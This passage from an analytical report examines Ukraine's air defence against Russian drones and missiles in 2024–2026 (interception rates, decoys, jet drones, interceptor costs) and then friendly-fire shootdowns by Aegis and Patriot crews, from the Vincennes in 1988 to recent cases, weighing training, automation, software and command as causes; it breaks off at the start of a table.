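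Ukraine is roughly in this position against ballistic missiles, which it stops mainly with Patriot. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* cites an estimate by the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann that European NATO states can obtain 400 to 500 Patriot interceptors and at most 100 Aster-30s a year. At two interceptors per target, that is enough to engage up to 300 missiles. Russia makes about 960 ballistic and hypersonic missiles a year, so even if Europe gave Ukraine every interceptor it obtained, Ukraine could engage less than a third of them.

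Money also limits the defence, but more slowly. The usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which divides what the defence spends to stop a weapon by what the attacker paid for it. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so firing two at a $60,000 Shahed gives a ratio of more than 130 to 1. That may still be worth it if the drone is heading for a transformer that supplies a city, but no defence can keep spending that much hundreds of times a night. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, argues that in a war on an industrial scale the attacker can almost always send more than the defender can afford to stop.

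Russia has also moved the ratio in its favour with new weapons. The S8000 Banderol, a small jet-powered cruise missile, costs a tenth as much as a Patriot interceptor, according to Welsch in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*. Kasapoglu notes in *Ukraine Military Situation Report* that Ukraine has to use either scarce missiles or fighter sorties against the Banderol.

The obvious answer is to make each shot cheaper. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* recommends lasers, microwave weapons, rapid-fire guns and low-cost interceptors. Ukraine has relied most on interceptor drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target. If an interceptor drone costs $3,000 and succeeds half the time, each success costs $6,000 on average, a tenth of the price of a Shahed. The defence still spends more than the attacker when the target is a $2,500 decoy, but a country can afford the sums involved.

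### Russia's drone campaign, 2024 to 2026

Russia launched about 11,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2024 and about 54,700 in 2025, according to Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII*. The share Ukraine intercepted fell from 98% in February 2025 to 80% in October. It then recovered unevenly, even as launches rose to a record, until faster drones began to arrive in large numbers.

| Month | Drones launched | Not intercepted | Intercepted |
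|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3,904 | 90 | 98% |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 1,077 | 80% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 987 | 81% |
| January 2026 | 4,442 | 751 | 83% |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | 658 | 87% |
| March 2026 | about 6,500 | 671 | about 90% |
| April 2026 | about 6,600 | 722 | 89% |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 634 | 91.5% |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 571 | 90.1% |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | about 640 | 86.8% |
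| November 2026 (nights only) | 6,421 | 1,137 | 82.3% |

Most of the rows up to July come from Welsch's series. The March launches are an estimate, because Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XV* gives only a combined total of 6,603 drones and missiles. The November row comes from Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026), an anonymous compilation of official reports. It lists more missiles shot down than launched, but its drone figures are consistent.

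Interceptor drones were probably a large part of the recovery. Each additional pilot adds another cheap channel for engaging targets. Welsch reports that by February 2026 interceptors accounted for about a third of the drones Ukraine brought down. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% between February and March.

Ukraine was making other improvements at the same time, so the interceptors' exact contribution is unknown. Air-defence units coordinated better, and Ukrainian hackers had access to Russian drone operators' accounts for six months, which gave the defence information about flight routes.

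Russia tried jet-powered versions of the Shahed in June 2025 but used few that year. Harasym and colleagues count about 350 launches in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop*, the drones fly at 370 to more than 500 km/h, too fast for many of the interceptors that Ukraine had just built in large numbers. In September Russia launched 2,730 of these drones, and Ukraine stopped about 55% of them.

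Ukraine has since partly caught up. In the week of 22–28 November it brought down 871 of 1,126 jet drones, or 77%, according to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Fenbert (2026) reports in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* that on 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80% or more.

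This improvement has depended heavily on F-16 fighters. Drapatyi said that they shoot down 40% of the jet drones that Ukraine stops, and that missiles for them are running short. In August, before the worst of the jet attacks, Justin Bronk of RUSI warned that using F-16s against drones was wearing out the aircraft. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026) reports Bronk's advice to save fighters and their missiles for cruise missiles and other targets that cheap systems can't reliably stop. By December Ukraine was instead using them heavily against jet drones, presumably because it had nothing else fast enough.

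### Who counts the drones

Nearly all of these figures come from the Ukrainian Air Force, which reports after each attack how many drones it detected and how many it stopped. Welsch, Anokhin and Owl Insight all build on official Ukrainian reports, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figures. The Air Force also has reasons to overstate or understate its success, since high rates reassure the public and low ones strengthen the case for more foreign aid.

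"Intercepted" covers drones that the defence jammed as well as those it shot down. A drone that was not intercepted did not necessarily hit anything. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, estimates that a quarter of the drones that got through in May 2026 missed their targets, compared with 2% the previous autumn. Welsch takes this as a sign of worse aim, but some of the drones that missed may have been decoys, which need not be aimed at a specific target.

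Decoys make the interception rate hard to interpret. In December 2025 Ukraine failed to intercept 987 of 5,131 drones, which gives the published rate of 81%. Anokhin puts the number of attack drones that month at 3,065. The rate that matters is the one for attack drones, which was 68% if all 987 that got through were attack drones and 81% if decoys and attack drones got through equally often. Anokhin counts 886 hits, which is 17% of all launches but 29% of attack drones.

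The interception rate could also understate how well the defence is working. A crew that learned to recognise decoys and let them pass would save ammunition and protect the country better, but its interception rate would fall. Drapatyi claims that Ukraine stops 95% to 100% of ordinary Shaheds, while the official rate in late November for ordinary Shaheds and decoys together was 91%. Crews may have been ignoring some decoys, or Drapatyi may have been quoting the rate from a good night.

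The split between decoys and attack drones is an estimate, and official sources have published one only since September 2025. Anokhin estimates that 41% of the drones launched in 2025 were decoys, while Welsch puts the share at 38% for December. The categories also vary between reports. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) gives a combined October 2026 total of 4,455 for ordinary Shaheds, Gerberas and other decoys. The ministry's *Ukraine's air defense intercepted more than 4,600 air targets in August* lists 1,876 ordinary Shaheds and no decoys, so comparing the two figures would exaggerate the increase.

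### Numbers, decoys or speed

From month to month, the share of Russian drones getting through has not risen with the number launched. It should have if Russia were simply sending more drones than Ukraine could engage. In 2025 Russia launched the fewest drones in April (2,422), and 16% of them hit something. It launched the most in July (6,297), and 11% hit, the lowest share of any month after March. In May 2026 it launched 42% more drones than in October 2025, but 41% fewer got through.

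Interception rates were also high on single nights with large raids. In February 2026 Ukraine's interception rate averaged 87%, but it was at least 89% on each of the four nights when Russia sent about 400 drones. In the large raids of 15 June, 2 July and 6 July it was between 93% and 96%, according to Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*. Anokhin found that in some of the largest and deepest attacks of 2025 only about 5% of the drones hit a target, compared with 40% to 50% in some attacks by 100 to 200 drones a day.

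Large and small raids tend to have different targets, so Welsch goes a little too far in concluding that saturation has brought Russia no greater success than smaller attacks spread across the regions. The large raids often aim at Kyiv. It has strong defences and is far enough inside the country to give crews a long time to engage, so both *c* and *T* are large. Many smaller attacks hit towns near the front or the border, where a drone may arrive minutes after the first warning. A few dozen drones could saturate the defence of such a town, while several hundred might not saturate Kyiv's.

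National monthly figures would not show this kind of saturation. Welsch notes that up to 50 drones may arrive over the Black Sea within 30 seconds. A team with two or three interceptors ready could not stop them all, even on a night when the country as a whole intercepted 95%.

Anokhin thinks that drones in the large raids serve mainly to exhaust the defences so that the missiles get through. This did not obviously help cruise missiles in the early summer, when Ukraine stopped 95% to 100% of them in the same three raids, compared with a June average of 79%. Ballistic missiles did get through, but more likely because of the shortage of Patriot interceptors than because of the drones.

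Decoys explain the changes even less well. Their share stayed between about 37% and 42% from October 2025 to February 2026, while the interception rate rose from 80% to 87%. Large raids contain a higher proportion of decoys, which could inflate the interception rate on those nights, but the pattern holds when only attack drones are counted. On the night of 26–27 December, Russia launched 519 drones, about 300 of them attack drones, and Anokhin records 25 hits, or 8% of the attack drones, compared with 29% for the month. When the defence has spare channels, decoys use up ammunition and flying hours without letting more drones through, so interception rates may not reflect the damage decoys do.

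The evidence for speed is better. In July 2026 Russia launched 15% fewer drones than in June, yet Ukraine's interception rate fell from 90.1% to 86.8%, which Welsch attributes mainly to the faster models. Faster drones leave the defence less time to engage them. A propeller drone flying at 200 km/h takes 30 minutes to cross a defended zone 100 km deep, and a jet flying at 600 km/h takes ten. A defence with four channels and one-minute engagements could engage 120 propeller drones but only 40 jets in those times. Speed also removes channels, since an interceptor drone can't be used against a target it can't catch. A drone at 600 km/h covers 5 km in half a minute, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* quotes a warning that at 500 to 700 km/h a delay of several dozen seconds may rule out an interception.

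Comparing Owl Insight's November figures for fast and slow drones gives an idea of the size of the effect.

| November 2026, nights | Launched | Stopped | Leakers | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-powered drones | 2,809 | 2,062 | 747 | 73% |
| Propeller drones and decoys | 3,612 | 3,222 | 390 | 89% |

Jets made up 44% of the launches but 66% of the drones that got through. If Ukraine had stopped jets as often as slower drones, about 690 drones would have got through instead of 1,137. By this estimate, speed accounts for roughly two-fifths of the drones that got through. The estimate is rough, partly because Russia may send jets to different places, and partly because the slower group includes most of the decoys, and nobody outside the Air Force knows how often those are intercepted.

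Jet-powered drones were still rare in autumn 2025, so speed cannot explain that season's poor results. Anokhin attributes them to attacks closer to the front and the border, antennas that resist jamming, and cameras and radio links that let operators steer drones around the defences. These changes made drones harder to stop, or left less time to stop them, without Russia needing to send more. Numbers still matter, because at a constant interception rate, twice as many drones means twice as many get through.

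### Ukrainian drones over Russia

Russia now faces the same problem on a larger scale. Its defence ministry claims to have shot down more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones between January and November 2026, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). The claimed daily average rose from 118 at the start of the year to more than 500 in November, and the ministry claimed 1,441 on the night of 16–17 November.

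The ministry doesn't publish how many drones Ukraine launched, so its figures don't show what share the defence intercepted. A record number of drones shot down may mean that the defence improved, that Ukraine sent more, or that officials inflated the count. Owl Insight considers the figures heavily manipulated, pointing to the many images of successful strikes on social media.

Those strikes are the better evidence. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) finds that Ukrainian attacks that month affected about 60% of Russia's oil-refining capacity, though they did not necessarily put all of that capacity out of action. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports RUSI's estimate that about 10% of attacking drones reach their targets when they saturate or break through Russian defences.

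That is close to the share that got past Ukraine's defences in the spring, so Russia's systems may not be much worse than Ukraine's. But Russia has too many refineries, depots and factories, spread over too large an area, to defend them all. It may have thousands of channels in total but only a few, or none, near the site Ukraine attacks.

Saturation accounts for only part of the damage to Russia, because Ukraine also destroys channels directly. Welsch compiled a database of more than 1,500 successful Ukrainian strikes since 2023 and found that attacks on Russian air defences were the most constant element, opening corridors for the drones that followed. Russia also increasingly has to fire modern, expensive interceptors at drones, and there are signs that its stocks of missiles for the older S-300 system are running down.

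### Interceptors and the war with Iran

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran used up a large share of the world's ballistic missile interceptors, a supply Ukraine also depends on. Stocks were already strained before the war. CSIS warned in December 2025 that the United States had used significant quantities that year, during the fighting between Israel and Iran and against Houthi attacks in the Red Sea. In February 2026 Germany offered Ukraine five more Patriot interceptors if other countries gave 30. Welsch estimated that this would be enough for one night of ballistic missile attacks of medium size.

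Ukraine intercepted 37% of Russia's ballistic missiles in the first quarter of 2026 but only 17% in April. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that helps to publish Welsch's series, says a shortage of interceptors after the Iran war probably caused the drop. The rate recovered to 26% in May and 41% in June. Across three large raids, it fell from 44% on 15 June to 17% on 2 July and zero on 6 July.

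Welsch concludes that the defence had run out of interceptors for ballistic missiles, which explains that fall better than overloaded crews do. Overload is unlikely because the defence stopped nearly all the cruise missiles and more than nine in ten drones in the same raids. But Ukraine does not publish its stocks, and Russia has also made its ballistic missiles harder to hit by having them dive more steeply. The rate for July as a whole was 28%, so any shortage was temporary.

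American forces in the Gulf also had trouble with cheap drones. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* reports that Iranian drones got through advanced American defences and did billions of dollars in damage, and that Ukrainian interceptor drones and specialists came to help protect American bases. Ukraine had plenty of experience with cheap interceptors but was short of expensive ones, so its president offered the Gulf states air-defence expertise in return for interceptor missiles.

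## Patriot and Aegis: how overloaded crews came to fire on friendly and civilian aircraft

A defence under pressure can let a weapon through, but it can also shoot down an aircraft that was no threat. Most false alarms waste some time or an interceptor, but this kind can kill everyone aboard. As with any detection threshold, making either mistake rarer makes the other more common.

The best-documented cases involve two American systems. Patriot is the Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Aegis, the Navy's system, links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and automates tasks such as classifying targets and choosing weapons to use against them.

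### An airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters, where it had gone to investigate reports of speedboats attacking merchant ships. It was exchanging gunfire with Iranian boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Radar operators on the ship mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio exchange that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. One operator reported a military IFF reply from the airliner, but the ship recorded only a civilian one.

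The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, according to *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents. Captain Will Rogers III ordered two missiles fired, which killed all 290 people on board the aircraft.

Several of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might, but the radar data showed it climbing. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first publicly gave an account much like the crew's. The Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later contradicted it on several points. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the two accounts on those points.

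| | First official account | Fogarty's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside its usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Investigators have offered at least four reasons for the mistake about altitude. One is that the display gave a target's altitude but did not show whether the target was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had pressed for such an indicator in the 1970s after serving in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of the equipment, but RCA did not add one. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads, on paper or with a calculator, during combat.

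Another possible reason is that the airliner's track number changed. *Machine Failing* relays a reconstruction from Dotterway's *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The Vincennes and a second American ship, the USS Sides, were following the airliner and sharing their tracks, but the Vincennes had numbered it 4474 and the Sides 4131. The software may have recognised the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131, and reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. The operators received no alert about the change. If someone on the Vincennes then asked for an update on 4474, they would have received data on the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

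Operators may also have mistaken the airliner's distance, which was falling as it approached, for its altitude. The inquiry pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack overlook or reinterpret evidence that doesn't fit. Later analysts have put more weight on information overload and awkward displays than on a shared bias.

The track-number account best explains why several people made the same mistake, because they would all have received the same wrong figure. But it is a reconstruction, and some accounts describe it as a freak occurrence. The crew's expectations may have mattered whichever account is right, since people who believed an attack was coming had little reason to question a figure that seemed to confirm it.

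When Fogarty's findings leaked in August, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that he had blamed the operators rather than Aegis. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Crowe and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, ruled out negligence, planned no discipline and put much of the responsibility on Iran. Carlucci nevertheless announced changes to the displays that show approaching targets, and psychological tests for Aegis operators. The Navy later paid for research on displays that would help crews make such decisions.

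### Patriot's two operating modes

The captain of the Vincennes had to decide to fire, but a Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps the crew track and classify objects, and an operator must authorise any launch.

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley reports that one of the manufacturer's engineers traced the automatic mode's firing logic to Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop Soviet nuclear missiles. Once someone had given Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle.

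That suited a nuclear war, in which objects arriving from space were very likely to be hostile and missing one would have been disastrous. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace shared with friendly and civilian aircraft, so a much smaller share of the objects it detects are real threats, and objects are easier to confuse. Hawley calls Patriot's firing logic "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly. In automatic mode, operators also have few chances to influence a decision without taking over completely.

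When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging a ballistic missile takes too many steps in too little time for people to do by hand. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but had no success. Over the following years the Army gave Patriot operators less training and required less experience of them.

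### Iraq, 2003

Patriot was used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

On 23 March a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, so the crew believed a missile was heading for their position. According to the British inquiry, they had about one minute to decide. The battery fired, killing the Tornado's two crew members. Hawley notes that the rules allowed firing on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, so the Patriot crew broke no rule if the classification was right.

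Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and destroyed it with a missile. No one was killed. Pilots had come to fear flying in areas that Patriot covered, because the radars locked on to them so often.

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The combinations work like this:

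| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

About a week later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators traced the false track to radar interference. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a track that looked like a ballistic missile's. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

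The director meant only to prepare, and expected to decide later whether to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the standby setting was the only thing preventing a launch. The first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own radar seeker as it nears its target. There was no missile, and the interceptor instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

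According to shorter accounts and Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Patriot mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The fuller account suggests a different remedy, because better software for telling aircraft from missiles might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the F/A-18 if the track came from interference.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it concluded there was enough information to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight. In both incidents the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

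The Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This greatly reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask for permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so none got through because of the restriction.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

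The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It destroyed eight and probably the ninth, and none of them did any damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 deployed Patriot batteries, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

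This is the base-rate problem again. By Hawley's count, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrong. (*Machine Failing* gives 25%, but it counts the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.) Yet there were 41,000 sorties, so Patriot wrongly engaged a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 sorties. For just 1% of engagements to be wrong, with the same nine missiles, it could have made no more than one mistake in about 450,000 sorties. One flight could pass several batteries, so the Defense Science Board puts the number of times a battery might have observed a friendly aircraft in the millions.

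The board identified three shortfalls but acknowledged that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes. The IFF system, Mode IV, performed very poorly. Training exercises had already shown this, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft also shared much less information than planners assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Army had trained operators to trust a largely automatic system suited to heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended repairing the IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over engagements.

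A sudden decision after a long wait overloaded these crews. None of them faced saturation. With nine missiles in a month spread over dozens of batteries, most crews probably never fired at one. Major General Michael Vane, who then ran the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Laboratory studies of vigilance have found similar trouble when people keep long watches for rare events.

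### Hawley's critique

In 2004 Vane asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how the Army had got into this position. The Hawley report traces the problem to the design. Engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what those tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train for them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully fix this, and the results did not reach the people who wrote the training.

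Training was mostly rote drills, so crews mistook skill at a routine for readiness. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry called the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. According to Hawley, the Patriot community's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

Hawley's broader point is that an operator's presence does not mean a person is in control. American policy requires "positive human control" over such weapons, but in Hawley's experience developers and commanders considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console. An operator supervising an automatic system has to stay alert while nothing happens, notice when the machine is wrong and take over within seconds, and people are bad at this. A crew without enough training will accept what the system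 does, which makes the battery fully automatic in practice. Hawley has come to doubt that anyone knows what adequate training for this job would be.

Hawley accepts that defending against a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires automation, because operators who insisted on controlling every engagement would fall behind. Hawley also warns about crews that trust the system too little. The difficulty is that the same battery may need nearly full automation for ten minutes and close human judgement for the rest of the month.

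After the war, the Army added oversight to firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became really proficient. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not go as planned.

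### The Gettysburg and its own aircraft

Shortly before two in the morning on 22 December 2024, two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was in charge of the carrier group's air defence, fired a missile at one of them, which had been refuelling other aircraft. The pilot at first assumed the missile was aimed at a drone or cruise missile launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking ships in the area. Then the missile turned towards the jet, and both crew members ejected before it hit.

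The second Super Hornet was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion, and then a second missile coming at them. They considered ejecting, but the pilot accelerated and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The Gettysburg's crew had identified both jets as Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation in detail. The carrier group had been in the Red Sea for a week and had launched its first strikes on Yemen only hours before. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. At that moment several of the ship's sources of information were missing or unreliable:

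- The IFF system had been failing intermittently throughout the deployment. It sometimes displayed out-of-date returns or failed to match replies to tracks.
- Link 16, the data link through which friendly ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding hours and days.
- A helicopter was landing on the ship, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the launches.
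- The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was broken, which may have been worse than having none. An aircraft's failure to reply makes it more suspicious only if the IFF works, but a crew that thinks it works will treat the silence as evidence.

The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had returned to the Red Sea three days earlier. Its crew had not taken part in planning that day's strikes. During the engagement, the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information, and people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

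The investigation held the captain responsible. It found that the decision to shoot was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", and "neither responsible nor prudent". It also found that earlier decisions, some outside the captain's control, had left the captain with a poor picture of the situation, and that the team in the ship's combat centre could not help the captain regain a clear one. Action at several levels could have prevented the launch. The published report does not name the captain, Justin Hodges, whom the Navy replaced a little over a month after the incident.

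The IFF fault also affected other Aegis ships. A Navy officer told TWZ that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, and another listed 15 training initiatives. The official press release, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. It omits the equipment failure.

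### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The facts of the largest recent case are much less certain. In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait within minutes of each other. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the official statement by the US command for the Middle East, reports that "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The statement does not identify the weapon, and the cause was still under investigation when it was issued.

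Many people assumed that a ground-based system such as Patriot was responsible. Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets with three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ could not confirm this in a March 2026 article, but wrote that the damage to one jet and the survival of all the crews were consistent with small missiles fired from behind.

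A video that appeared soon afterwards seems to show one of the F-15Es close to an F/A-18, which, if genuine, makes the mistake harder to understand. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, that a pilot might make such an error once, perhaps after a ground controller wrongly described the aircraft as hostile, but not three times. Visual identification has failed before. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq after looking at them, killing 26 people.

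A third version comes from Iran, where state television in June broadcast an interview with three pilots who claimed to have bombed an American base in Kuwait in two old F-5 fighters, flying below 50 feet to avoid detection. They said the raid had confused the Kuwaitis so much that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, treats the report of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 as uncorroborated. The Iranian pilots could have taken that detail from the press, and they had an interest in claiming credit.

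No final report on the incident appears to have come out. On 5 October 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still cited only the statement from March. The case is evidence that friendly fire can happen during a mixed attack by aircraft, missiles and drones, but little can be learned from it about how this happens until investigators publish more. If a fighter pilot fired at close range, Patriot's automatic mode was not involved.

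In another loss since then, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected safely. CENTCOM blamed another US aircraft in its preliminary assessment and noted that Iran had just launched several drones and missiles at ships and American forces, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said American forces had fired on the jet. That investigation is also still open.

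### Training, automation, software or command

The inquiries and their critics offer four main explanations for these accidents, and each leads to a different remedy.

There is good evidence that inadequate training contributed to these incidents. The Army's board criticised the Patriot crews' preparation, and the Gettysburg's sailors had barely worked with the carrier group they were defending. On the Vincennes, the officer who directed the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and, according to a colleague quoted by Newsweek, stuck notes on the screen. But better training would not have fixed the Gettysburg's IFF, and *Machine Failing* questions whether even an excellent crew could have processed the Vincennes's data reliably in combat.

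Automatic firing explains less about these incidents than the discussion of autonomous weapons might suggest. It was decisive in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, but on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg the captain chose to fire. The Aegis and Patriot cases all involved automation at an earlier stage, where software merges tracks, classifies objects or displays an identity. By the time somebody had to decide, the crew had a false or incomplete picture and little chance of checking it in the time left.

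*Machine Failing* looks further back, at how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors write the requirements, build the system and only then let operators test it, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the Aegis requirements in one meeting of a few hours. Hawley recalled that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already paid for it.

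A failure in the 1991 Gulf War is perhaps the clearest example, though there Patriot let a Scud through rather than firing on a friendly aircraft. Patriot's clock lost precision if the computer ran for a long time without a restart. The developers knew this and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran.

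This explanation competes with the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. Hawley applies the term to the Patriot shootdowns. The false track behind the F/A-18's loss fits the theory fairly well, as *Machine Failing* concedes, because developers would have had trouble foreseeing it. The poor IFF fits less well, since the Army had already seen it fail in exercises. The type of accident was foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation said that Hawley's own 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

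The acquisition explanation accounts for why a fault was present, but not for why it led to disaster on one day and not on thousands of others. The same acquisition process also produced the Patriots that engaged all nine Iraqi missiles.

Official inquiries have tended to focus on the people present, but have treated them very differently. Nobody was disciplined after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, and a covering memorandum to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) even ordered an administrative censure withdrawn. But the Army's board wanted to reprimand the Patriot director, and the Navy found against the Gettysburg's captain. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Vincennes report and none to RCA. It argues that the military officers who usually staff these boards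 avoid implicating the officials who bought the system.

Command responsibility still matters, most clearly on the Gettysburg, where nobody had told the sailors on duty about a fault that others on board knew of, though doing so would have been easy. But in several of these cases, a modest change to the equipment would probably have prevented the mistake without requiring anyone to perform better under stress. A working IFF would have identified the Super Hornets. An arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might have corrected the Vincennes crew, if they were looking at the right track. Requiring a separate command to fire after the launchers came to ready would have given the Patriot director the pause they expected. This is a reason to put design and acquisition first when deciding what to fix, even when an inquiry has good grounds for blaming a commander.

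### Overload without decoys

The airliner, Tornado and Super Hornet cases involve overload, ambiguity and faulty equipment rather than deliberate decoys. A real attack was usually in progress or expected.

| Case | Threat at the time | What the crew believed the object was |
|---|---|---|
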